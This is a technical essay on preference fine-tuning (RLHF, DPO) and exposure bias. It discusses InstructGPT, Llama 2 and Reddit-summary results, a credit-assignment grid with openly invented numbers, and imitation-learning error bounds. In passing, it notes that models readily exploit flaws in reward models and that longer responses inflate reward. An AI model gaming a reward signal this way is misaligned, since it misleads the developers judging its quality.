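# How much of preference fine-tuning's benefit comes from correcting exposure bias

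## What preference fine-tuning changes, and why exposure bias might explain its gains

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text and then adapt it to its intended use, usually in two steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. Preference fine-tuning then trains it on judgments about which of two or more responses is better. Models trained with both steps usually do better in human evaluations than models trained with SFT alone.

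The obvious explanation for preference fine-tuning's gains over SFT is that the judgments carry information that the examples lack. But many forms of preference fine-tuning also train the model on text it wrote itself, which ordinary SFT does not. This might account for some or much of the improvement by correcting exposure bias, the mismatch between learning to continue other people's text during SFT and having to continue its own text in use. Comparing a model before and after preference fine-tuning cannot show how much, because the judgments and the model's own text are introduced together.

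### From demonstrations to preferences

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a response of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the response that comes before token $t$. A model with parameters $\theta$ gives the response the probability

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\,\cdots\,\pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T}),$$

with one factor for each token.

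The prompt together with $y_{<t}$ is the prefix, the text the model has in front of it when it chooses the next token. SFT takes a dataset $D$ of prompts with example responses, called demonstrations, and minimizes

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model assigns the demonstrated token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Every prefix in the sum comes from a demonstration, so even if the model would have gotten the fifth token wrong, it is trained to predict the sixth from a prefix that contains the correct fifth token.

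Demonstrations are expensive, and people find it easier to compare responses than to write or grade them. Durrett's *Lecture 20*, a set of university course slides, uses the example of asking who was US president during the Second World War. It is hard to decide what score "Franklin D. Roosevelt, Harry Truman" deserves, or on what scale, but easy to see that it is better than an answer that lists Herbert Hoover first.

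A reward model turns such comparisons into scores. It reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, under which a judge prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ with probability

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean a coin toss, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the comparisons that people have made, with $y_w$ now standing for the response the judge chose. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

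The standard recipe dates from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built OpenAI's InstructGPT models from GPT-3. They ran SFT on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. For the reward model, they used 33,000 prompts and had labelers rank four to nine responses at a time, most of them samples from SFT models. Reward models trained this way predicted the choices of labelers outside the training group 69.6% of the time. Labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, so the reward models predicted a labeler's choice nearly as well as another labeler would.

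With a reward model in hand, developers can train the language model by reinforcement learning. The objective is

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ supplies only prompts, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model after SFT. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's distribution over responses has moved from the SFT model's. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x))$ over the new model's own responses. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps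 the responses close to those the reward model was trained on. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), samples a response, obtains its score, and adjusts the probabilities of its tokens accordingly.

The responses in this objective come from $\pi_\theta$, the current model, so training is on-policy. It differs from SFT in both the source of the learning signal and the source of the prefixes.

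The two need not change together. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. For a given reward $r$, the best possible model is

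$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, normally the SFT model, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over all possible responses. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

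The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels. Putting the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

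The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability, relative to the reference model, faster than the rejected one. At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$ for every pair. Durrett shows from the gradient that training then gives the most weight to pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order.

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of compared responses, so all the prefixes come from stored text. This is called offline preference fine-tuning. Developers can also sample new pairs from the model during training, have them judged, and apply the same loss, which is called online preference fine-tuning. A model trained with the DPO loss may therefore have learned from prefixes in stored text or from prefixes it generated during training.

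### How large the gain is

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using the posters' own summaries as demonstrations. They measured how often labelers preferred a model's summary to the poster's. Labelers preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. On a seven-point scale of overall quality, labelers gave full marks to 45% of the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model and 20% of those from the SFT model of the same size.

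The feedback models did better partly because they wrote longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues attribute about a third of the gap between the feedback and SFT models at 6.7 billion parameters to length. After a correction for length, the larger feedback model's summaries still beat the posters' own about 65% of the time.

The comparison is more direct for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues used their 175-billion-parameter SFT model as the baseline, and labelers preferred InstructGPT's output 73.4% of the time, plus or minus two points. Two equally good models would each be preferred half the time. A 73.4% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale.

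These figures date from 2020 and 2022 and describe models that are weak by today's standards, but they show a sizeable gain to explain. In both studies, the winning model had learned from human comparisons and had also trained on text it generated, so neither result shows how much each contributed to the gain.

### What counts as exposure bias

Let $d_{\text{data}}$ be the distribution of prefixes in the demonstrations and $d_\theta$ the distribution of prefixes that the model reaches when it generates text itself. Let $\ell_\theta(s)$ be the model's expected error in choosing the next token after prefix $s$. SFT lowers the average of $\ell_\theta$ over $d_{\text{data}}$, but the quality of the output a user gets depends on the average over $d_\theta$. Exposure bias is the mismatch between these two distributions, together with the errors it causes. In their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*,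 Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly separate the prefixes a model tends to reach from the tokens it tends to choose after them. They note that training on outside text may never directly correct errors that arise only on the model's own prefixes.

A model adding up a bill might write in its second line that 17 times 6 is 112, when it is 102. Worked examples in a training set seldom contain a false line followed by a correction, so SFT gives the model little practice at recovering from such an error, and it may carry the wrong figure through to the end. Imitation learning theory gives precise bounds on how much such errors can compound over a long response.

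Given this definition, we can test whether exposure bias caused a fault in the model's output by replacing the model's own prefix with a correct one from the data. If the fault persists, exposure bias did not cause it. People often apply the term to weaknesses of SFT that would persist even with a correct prefix.

One of these is the loss itself. The SFT loss penalizes each improbable token without regard to the harm done, so it may penalize an invented fact no more than an unusual synonym. Stiennon and colleagues list this as a separate cause from low-quality demonstrations and the shift in distribution when a model generates text. Only the last of these is exposure bias. The effects are hard to separate in practice. Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT models' loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after one pass through the data, yet they trained for sixteen passes because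 human ratings kept improving. This is good evidence that the loss is a poor guide to quality. But labelers rated text that the models had generated, whereas the loss used prefixes from the demonstrations, so both the loss's disregard for harm and exposure bias could have contributed to the divergence.

Imperfect demonstrations are a separate problem from exposure bias. A model that imitated its data perfectly on every prefix it could reach would have no exposure bias, but it would still reproduce the bad examples along with the good. In the Reddit study, labelers gave full marks to only 23% of the posters' own summaries, so a model that imitated the posters perfectly would also get full marks only 23% of the time.

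The third confusion is treating any benefit of on-policy training as a cure for exposure bias. If responses were only one token long, exposure bias would be impossible, because the only prefix would be the prompt, which comes from the user in both training and use. Sampling answers from the model and rewarding the good ones could still improve it. It could find answers that no demonstration contained, and it would learn which of its most probable answers are bad.

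Fresh samples also help keep the reward model accurate. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its family of open chat models, describes weekly batches of new comparisons between outputs of the latest versions, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy as the language model's outputs move away from the text the reward model was trained on. Gains from a more accurate reward model would show up as a benefit of on-policy training, even though they would not come from the language model practicing on its own prefixes.

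### The argument that exposure bias explains much of the gain

In 2024 Ran Wei asked why anyone needs preference fine-tuning if SFT works well enough, and made the case that exposure bias is a reason. Researchers often attribute the repetition and other degenerate output known in SFT models to exposure bias. Reinforcement learning from human feedback exposes the model to its own behavior, so it can plausibly correct the problem. It may also let the model exceed the demonstrations, which pure imitation cannot do.

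To separate these advantages, Wei considers inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations and then trains the learner on its own behavior using that reward. According to Wei, SFT can neither correct exposure bias nor outperform its data, inverse reinforcement learning can only correct exposure bias, and reinforcement learning from human feedback can do both.

Wei then questions the second advantage. A model can exceed the demonstrations only if the learned reward is accurate enough and the demonstrations leave enough room for improvement. Wei thinks the reward is unlikely to be accurate enough, because models readily exploit flaws in reward models, and notes that developers take great trouble over the quality of their demonstrations. If preference fine-tuning rarely exceeds the demonstrations by much, the remaining advantage is correcting exposure bias. Wei concludes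 only that it is "possible" that a lot of the gains arise this way.

The empirical support is a plot in *Llama 2* of the rewards of successive versions of the chat model. Wei reads the curve labelled "Annotation" as the SFT model and the one labelled "Mix" as the pretrained model. On this reading, SFT accounts for most of the increase in reward from the pretrained model to the preference-tuned ones, leaving little for other factors to explain.

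The caption does not support the second label. It describes the curves as running "from SFT models towards RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), with "models" in the plural and no mention of a pretrained model, so "Mix" should be another SFT model. Meta's team began SFT with public instruction data and later got notably better results from a smaller number of carefully written examples, 27,540 in the end. Judging from this training history, "Mix" probably refers to a mixture of those sources. If so, the wide gap between "Mix" and "Annotation" reflects the difference between worse and better demonstrations, and the plot does not show how much SFT improves a pretrained model.

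Before the fifth version, Meta's team did "RLHF" without PPO. They sampled several responses to each prompt from recent versions of the model, kept the one that the reward model ranked highest, and fine-tuned on those responses in much the same way as in SFT. Nearly every curve on the preference-tuned side reflects training on text that the model's recent versions generated and the reward model selected.

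Even if the "Annotation" model does come close to the preference-tuned ones, that would show only that the remaining gain is small. The gain could still come entirely from preference information, or entirely from training on the model's own prefixes.

The premise even counts somewhat against the conclusion. The plot shows rewards for responses that each model generated itself, so the SFT model's curve already reflects any harm from exposure bias. A high curve means that harm is modest, at least as measured by the reward model. Meta's team also compared 180 handwritten demonstrations with samples from the resulting SFT model and found the samples often competitive with the human writing, which would be unlikely if exposure bias severely damaged the model's output.

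Meta's team explains the plot without appealing to prefixes. The quality of annotators' writing varies widely, and an SFT model learns to imitate the worst of it along with the best. Annotators are more consistent when they compare responses. A reward model soon learns to give poor responses low scores, and preference fine-tuning then makes such responses less common. This explanation, the problem of imperfect demonstrations, fits the plot at least as well as Wei's does. It is still an interpretation, because the team did not vary the source of the prefixes either.

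Reward scores also don't measure quality directly. Durrett reports work on an older set of comparisons in which longer responses accounted for 85% of the reward that PPO added. Durrett notes that this effect is weaker with the much larger datasets now in use, but reward can still change for reasons that neither side of the argument is considering.

The remaining argument for exposure bias is by elimination, and it depends on doubting that preference fine-tuning makes a model better than its demonstrations. In the Reddit study that doubt looks misplaced. A model that imitated the posters perfectly would tie with them and win 50% of comparisons. The large SFT model won 43%, so exposure bias and all its other failures of imitation together lowered its win rate by about seven points. The much smaller model trained on human feedback won 61%, eleven points above a tie. The seven-point bound is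 rough, because Stiennon and colleagues had every model pick its most probable token at each step, which can make a model write better than the average of its data. Summary length also affects the comparison. But casual summaries by Reddit users leave room for improvement, and by Wei's own conditions preference information should matter more there than with expert demonstrations. The share of the benefit that comes from correcting exposure bias may well differ between training sets.

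### A grid for dividing the credit

Doing better than an argument by elimination requires varying two factors separately: whether the model trains on its own prefixes, and whether the training signal contains preference information. This gives four kinds of training. SFT has neither factor, offline preference fine-tuning has only preference information, and online preference fine-tuning has both. The fourth kind trains the model on its own prefixes without preference information.

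The remaining cell, training on the model's own prefixes without preferences, is less familiar. In this approach, which we call on-policy imitation, the model writes part of a response, and a demonstrator or a stronger model supplies the token that should come next. Zhao and colleagues classify methods similarly, mainly by where the text comes from and secondarily by the form of the training signal. They note that learning from a teacher model can fall on either side of the main division.

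The numbers in the following table are invented. Each is a win rate, in percent, against the same fixed opponent.

| | No preference information | Preference information |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes from the data | SFT: 40 | Offline preference fine-tuning: 50 |
| The model's own prefixes | On-policy imitation: 46 | Online preference fine-tuning: 62 |

Going from SFT to online preference fine-tuning raises the win rate from 40% to 62%, a gain of 22 points. The share of that gain due to the model's own prefixes depends on whether they are added before or after the preference information. Adding them first raises the win rate from 40% to 46%, which makes their share 6/22, or 27%. Adding them last raises it from 50% to 62%, which makes their share 12/22, or 55%. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the two ingredients interact. The prefixes alone add 6 points and the preference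 information alone adds 10, so the other 6 points of the gain appear only when both are present.

Converting the win rates to differences on the Bradley–Terry scale leaves the shares at 27% and 55%, so the dependence on order doesn't come from using percentages. Own prefixes can also have the larger share when they come first. If on-policy imitation scored 54 and offline preference fine-tuning 56, with the other two cells unchanged, the ingredients would largely be repairing the same faults, and the share of own prefixes would be 14/22 when they came first and 6/22 when they came last. Without an interaction between the ingredients, the share would be the same in either order. Averaging the two orders gives 9/22 for the numbers in the table, but the average is a convention for dividing up the interaction and doesn't explain it.

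Real methods also fit the cells imperfectly. The stored responses in offline preference fine-tuning are often sampled from the SFT model, as most of those compared in InstructGPT were, so their prefixes start out very close to what the model itself would generate and become less so only as training changes the model. On-policy imitation with a stronger teacher changes more than the prefixes, because the teacher adds knowledge that the original demonstrations did not contain, so the benefit may exceed what better prefixes alone would give.

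Most experiments fill in only two of the four cells. Comparing offline with online preference fine-tuning covers the right-hand column, but the difference also includes any benefit fresh samples bring through discovery and a better-informed judge. Comparing SFT with on-policy imitation covers the left-hand column, so it can't show whether the effect of on-policy training depends on using preferences.

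## When small errors compound: bounds from imitation learning

Researchers in imitation learning study how machines can learn a task, such as steering a car, from demonstrations. They encountered exposure bias long before large language models existed. A car that drifts slightly toward the edge of the road gets a view that a good driver's demonstrations don't include, so it may steer worse from there.

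Their framework also applies to text. The state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and an action's only effect is to add that token to the prefix. The policy, their term for the rule for choosing actions, is the language model. SFT corresponds to behavior cloning, the simplest imitation learning method, which trains a policy to predict what the demonstrator did in each state the demonstrator visited.

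### The quadratic bound

Suppose each token of a response costs between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a $T$-token response written by policy $\pi$. Let $\pi_E$ be the demonstrator, usually called the expert. On prefixes from the demonstrations, the trained model picks a token the expert would not have picked with average probability $\epsilon$. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost can grow with the square of the horizon:

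$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + T^2\epsilon.$$

Until its first mistake, the model has written exactly what the expert would have written, so it is still on the kind of prefixes it was trained on. If $\epsilon_t$ is its error rate at step $t$ on those prefixes, the chance that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. The chance of any mistake in the whole response is therefore at most $\epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_T = T\epsilon$. After a mistake, the model is on prefixes that SFT never trained it on, so the bound assumes the maximum loss of 1 on every token. A mistake therefore adds at most $T$ to the loss of a response, and mistakes add at most $T \times T\epsilon = T^2\epsilon$ to the expected loss.

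This version assumes the expert has one right token for each prefix. In ordinary text, several next tokens may be equally good, so $\epsilon$ must instead measure how far the model's next-token probabilities are from the expert's. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

Take a response of 100 tokens and an error chance of 0.001 at each. If the first mistake spoils that token and all later ones, token $t$ is bad whenever the model has slipped at or before $t$, which has probability $1 - 0.999^t$. The expected loss is

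$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} \left(1 - 0.999^t\right) \approx 4.9 \text{ tokens}.$$

If the model recovers immediately, each mistake affects only one token and the expected loss is $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$. Mistakes are equally rare with and without recovery, so the 49-fold difference in expected loss comes entirely from what happens after them. About 9.5% of responses contain a mistake, and without recovery those responses lose an average of 51 tokens each.

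The bound for this example is 10, about twice the 4.9 we just calculated, because it also covers cases where the errors come early. If the model had a 10% chance of a fatal mistake on the first token and no chance of one later, its average error rate would still be 0.001, and its expected loss would be exactly 10.

Quadratic growth also appears in a less extreme setting. Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, cite a result of Matti Kääriäinen about labeling a sequence with zeros and ones, where each label depends on the one before. A classifier that learned from correct previous labels, with error rate $\epsilon$, can make an expected

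$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{t}}{2}$$

errors when it has to rely on its own. The same formula comes out if we assume that a wrong label makes the next one wrong too, until a second mistake happens to cancel the first. Daumé and colleagues approximate this as $T/2$ for small $\epsilon$ or large $T$. Only the second condition is right. For small $\epsilon$ at a fixed length, the number of errors grows in proportion to $T^2\epsilon$ and is far below half the sequence. The table gives expected losses for an error rate of 0.001.

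| Tokens | Immediate recovery | Second mistake cancels the first | No recovery | Bound $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 368 | 1,000 |

Making the response ten times longer multiplies the loss by ten if the model recovers from errors immediately and by about 75 if it never recovers. These calculations show what could happen. Researchers have separately measured how fast errors grow in real language models.

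### Learning from the learner's own states

The obvious remedy is to train the policy on states that it reaches itself. Daumé and colleagues' SEARN algorithm does this for problems such as labeling the words of a sentence. It starts with a policy that looks up the right answers in the training data. In each round, the current policy produces a full output for every training example. At each state along the way, SEARN tries every possible action, lets the current policy finish the output, and records how much worse the result is than with the best action. It trains a classifier on these differences and mixes it into the current policy, so that a random draw determines whether the new classifier or the old policy makes each decision. The policy relies less on the looked-up answers with each round, and SEARN removes them at the end.

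With the right settings, the final policy's loss exceeds the starting policy's by at most

$$2T\ln T\;\ell_{\text{avg}} + \frac{(1+\ln T)\,c_{\max}}{T},$$

where $\ell_{\text{avg}}$ is the classifiers' average loss and $c_{\max}$ is the expected loss of the worst possible output. The growth is nearly linear in $T$. The settings in the proof are impractical, since they call for $2T^3 \ln T$ rounds, or about nine million for a sequence of 100 labels. Daumé and colleagues describe them as pessimistic and tune the mixing rate on held-out data instead.

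On our grid, SEARN differs from SFT in two ways. The policy trains on its own prefixes, and it also learns how much each choice harms the finished output. If SEARN improved results, we could not tell which of the two differences was responsible.

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) changes only the states the policy is trained on. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, first train a policy on the expert's own runs. The policy then performs the task while the expert records the action it would have taken in each state the policy reaches. They add these records to the dataset, retrain on all the data so far, and repeat, keeping the version that does best on validation data. The expert can take some of the steps in early rounds, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the dataset with states a better one would never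 visit. Ross and colleagues often got the best results by letting the policy take every step after the first round. DAgger beat earlier methods on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., and they also tested it on handwriting recognition. Applied to a language model, DAgger is what we called on-policy imitation.

The guarantee for this kind of training is linear in the horizon, but it contains another quantity. Let $\epsilon'$ be the policy's error rate on states it reaches itself. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes every later step. Then

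$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + u\,T\epsilon'.$$

To see why, imagine that the policy writes the first $t$ tokens and the expert writes the rest. With $t=0$ the cost is $J(\pi_E)$, and with $t=T$ it is $J(\pi)$. Moving the handover one token later changes the cost only if the policy's token differs from the expert's, and then it adds at most $u$. After $T$ moves, the expected increase is at most $uT\epsilon'$.

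A task is recoverable when $u$ is small. If the expert can get back to a normal state within a few steps of any mistake, $u$ does not depend on $T$ and the bound is linear in $T$. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. Ross and colleagues note that $u$ is at most 1 if the cost simply counts disagreements with the expert. This helps little with text, because that cost doesn't measure what a reader cares about. In the previous section's example, the model wrote on a bill that 17 times 6 is 112. The reader of that bill wants the right total and doesn't care whether each later token is what a careful writer would have put after the mistake.

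How much on-policy imitation can help in our example depends on whether the response is recoverable after a mistake, which varies with the task and the expert. The loss of 4.9 tokens could arise in two ways, both of which look like compounding errors. An expert may have been able to rescue the response after the first mistake, while the model failed because it had never seen such a prefix. Training the model on its own prefixes could then bring the loss down toward 0.1. Or the first mistake may have made a good response impossible, in which case practice at continuing from it wouldn't help, and only making first mistakes rarer would.

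Even on a recoverable task, $\epsilon'$ may not be small. DAgger's guarantee uses the error of the best single policy on all the states collected during training. A policy with limited capacity may be unable to copy the expert on both ordinary states and the unusual ones its own mistakes lead to.

### When imitation does not compound

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given, so it does not determine what error rate SFT achieves or how that rate depends on response length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) examined this question and reached a much more favorable conclusion about plain imitation. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) restate that result for sequence models in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*.

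The SFT loss is a sum of logarithms over tokens, and this sum equals $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the negative log probability of the whole response. Minimizing it therefore finds the model under which the complete demonstrations are most probable, and standard statistical theory shows how close the fitted distribution over responses comes to the expert's. A convenient measure of closeness is the Hellinger distance, whose square for a given prompt is

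$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_y \left(\sqrt{P(y)} - \sqrt{Q(y)}\right)^2.$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they have no response in common. Let $\Pi$ be the set of models that training can choose from, for simplicity a finite one, and suppose that it contains the expert. After training on $n$ demonstrations, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$D_H^2(P_{\hat\pi}, P_{\pi_E}) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

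The bound on the distance between the model's responses and the expert's shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. It depends on the number of candidate models but not on the response length $T$. For any score of whole responses between 0 and 1, the model's expected score is at most $D_H$ below the expert's. With a million candidate models, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.01$, the shortfall is at most 0.06, whether responses are ten tokens long or ten thousand.

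This is compatible with the quadratic bound because the error rate falls as responses get longer. To keep the share of spoiled responses at 9.5% when they grow from 100 tokens to 1,000, a model has to cut its error rate per token from 0.001 to about 0.0001. Longer demonstrations contain more tokens to learn from, and SFT can achieve that cut with the same number of demonstrations if the model uses the same parameters at every position, as language models do. If each position had its own parameters, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow at least in proportion to $T$, and the bound would grow with it. The model doesn't need to be able to recover from errors here, because it rarely leaves the expert's distribution.

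The possible shortfall depends on the scale of the score. If a model can lose a full point on every token, it can lose $T$ points in total, and the possible shortfall has to be multiplied by $T$. This extra factor comes from adding up more tokens and would be there even if errors did not compound.

In online imitation, such as DAgger, the learner can consult the expert during training. Foster, Block and Misra also proved that online imitation cannot improve on offline imitation with the log loss unless one makes further assumptions about the policy class. This is a worst-case result, so access to the expert may still help on a particular task. In two of their test environments, the gap between the cloned policy and the expert did not widen with the horizon, and in one of these, an Atari game, it narrowed slightly.

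So the quadratic bound, though correct, is a poor reason to expect large gains from on-policy training, because a model that fits its demonstrations well may have far less error than the bound allows. Anyone who argues that exposure bias matters has to show that a condition of the favorable result fails in practice.

Several of these conditions plausibly fail in practice. The result applies to the model that minimizes the SFT loss, but developers don't always use that model. The InstructGPT team, for example, kept training for many passes after the loss on held-out data began to rise. The result also applies to responses sampled from the model's own distribution. Many applications lower the temperature, which changes that distribution by making likely tokens even likelier. Cundy and Ermon (2023) note in *SequenceMatch* that repetition and gibberish are especially common at low temperatures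 and in smaller models. The observation about smaller models is relevant to the condition theorists have studied most closely, which is that the model class contains the expert.

### When the model cannot match the expert

A class of models is misspecified if none of its members matches the expert exactly. A small model may be unable to represent everything a large one does, and a human writer may draw on knowledge that the model lacks. The best one can then ask is that training find a model nearly as good as the best in the class. Rohatgi and colleagues express this with an approximation factor $C$:

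$$D_H^2(P_{\hat\pi}, P_{\pi_E}) \le C \cdot \min_{\pi\in\Pi} D_H^2(P_\pi, P_{\pi_E}) + (\text{an error that vanishes as } n \text{ grows}).$$

A factor of 1 means that with enough data, training finds the best available model. For next-token prediction with the log loss, they show that $C$ can grow at least in proportion to $T$. In some cases, the best model in the class has a squared distance of $\epsilon^2$ from the expert, but training selects a model whose squared distance is of order $\epsilon^2 T$, up to a constant limit. More data does not help, because the worse model has a lower expected log loss.

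An invented example shows how this can happen. Model A copies the expert perfectly on 99.9% of prompts. On the rest, it gives each of the expert's tokens a tenth of the correct probability. Its average excess loss is $0.001 \times \ln 10$, or 0.0023 per token. Model B is slightly off on every token of every response, with an excess loss of 0.0022, so training favors B. But A's squared distance from the expert is at most 0.002 at any response length, because it fails on only one prompt in a thousand. If B's small deviations are independent, its squared distance is about 0.011 for responses of ten tokens and 0.85 for responses of a thousand. Log loss penalizes A at every token of a few responses that have already failed, so minimizing it sacrifices near-perfect behavior on all the others.

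Rohatgi and colleagues devised variants of the log loss that behave better in extreme cases, but the factor still grows roughly in proportion to $T$. They proved that this growth is unavoidable for any method that sets the model's behavior at each position using only the expert's behavior up to that position and the method's own earlier choices. Such methods include minimizing a loss that sums a separate term for each token, and some forms of online imitation, such as Ross and Bagnell's forward training, which trains a separate policy for each step on the states that the earlier policies reach. Training a model on its own prefixes is therefore not enough by itself to avoid this growth.

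The proof for this wider family uses models that share no parameters between positions, unlike real language models. The misspecification is also tiny, since the best model's squared distance from the expert is $2^{-T}$, which stays close to zero even when multiplied by $T$. The theorem therefore establishes how the ratio grows, but not that the resulting harm is ever large. For the ordinary log loss, the example shows that the harm can be large. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether online methods outside the family can do better.

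Their positive result matters more for deciding how much credit correcting exposure bias deserves. The $\rho$-estimator keeps $C$ constant at any length, using the same stored demonstrations as SFT. It compares the probabilities that two candidate models give to a whole response, and it caps how much any one response can count, so a few extreme cases can't dominate the comparison. It takes too much computation to use on real language models, and under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can do nearly as well even for a simple class of sequence models. But the result shows that the demonstrations contain enough information for a learner to avoid this kind of compounding without ever training on its own prefixes.

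Preference fine-tuning also evaluates whole responses, so the barrier for token-by-token losses doesn't apply to it. No theorem here shows that it does better. If it does, some of the improvement on long responses could come from evaluating the response as a whole rather than from training on the model's own prefixes, even if the original problem was compounding error.

These results suggest that errors should compound only modestly in a large pretrained model that learns from ordinary demonstrations, because the model can represent the demonstrator's behavior fairly closely and shares its parameters across positions. The case for exposure bias is stronger when a small student learns to imitate a large teacher, which Rohatgi and colleagues give as an example of misspecification. There may be no setting of the student's parameters that reproduces the teacher, and the damage can grow with the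 length of the response. Access to the teacher's token probabilities removes some of the worst cases for the log loss, but in their analysis the factor still grows with $T$. If training on the model's own text helps anywhere, it should help here, and on-policy distillation tests this. A large model can also be misspecified, for example when annotators write answers using facts it never learned.

### Whether a model that only adds tokens can recover

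The usual justification for interactive training methods such as DAgger is that learners see their mistakes and learn to recover from them. A driver who drifts toward the edge of the road, for example, can steer back to the middle, and after a few seconds the drift no longer matters. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that this justification does not obviously apply to a language model, which can only append tokens, unless it has some way to backtrack.

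Others have treated the same property as a basic weakness of these models. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) gives the example of a puzzle about the prices of a pen and a pencil, in which the model is told to answer first and explain afterwards. A model that gets the answer wrong is committed to it before doing any of the working. According to *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026), the model cannot roll back an early error, so the error may spread through the rest of the reasoning.

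A model can still correct an error by appending text. After "17 times 6 is 112" it can write "that should be 102" and use the right figure from then on. The false statement stays in the text, but the final total can still be correct. In the linear bound, $u$ is then the penalty for a few extra tokens and a visible error. Models that write out their reasoning before answering can often make and fix such errors in text the reader never looks at.

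How good this reply is depends on the task. If only the final answer to a long calculation counts, most mistakes are easy to repair. A one-sentence summary with an invented fact is harder to rescue, because a correction would spoil the summary even if it removed the falsehood. If a program runs the output exactly as written, one wrong character may make it fail, and no later token can fix that. The value of $u$ therefore varies between kinds of output, and the benefit of practicing recovery should vary too. A model also reaches many unfamiliar prefixes without making a mistake, for instance by choosing an unusual phrase, and it can learn to continue those well even in tasks where mistakes can't be undone.

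Some researchers have tried to remove this restriction by letting the model revise text it has already generated. Cundy and Ermon added a backspace action that deletes the previous token, because after a bad token there may be no natural way to continue. On text generation and arithmetic, their models did better than models trained with the ordinary loss. But they also replaced the training loss with one that takes account of text the model generates, so this comparison does not show how much backspacing helped. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025) instead has the model go back over a window of recent tokens during generation and replace some of them.

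The ability to delete does not by itself produce better text. In *Reviser* (2026), models trained to delete tokens as they write did so at least once in 93–97% of outputs. A separate model, GPT-2 small, gave the deleted tokens a median probability of 0.002, compared with 0.085 for the tokens that stayed. The replacement was more likely than the deleted token about 70% of the time, but almost any new token would be more likely than one so improbable, and the finished texts were no less repetitive. *Reviser* calls this local clean-up. The models were small (one had 100 million parameters), so larger ones might use deletion better.

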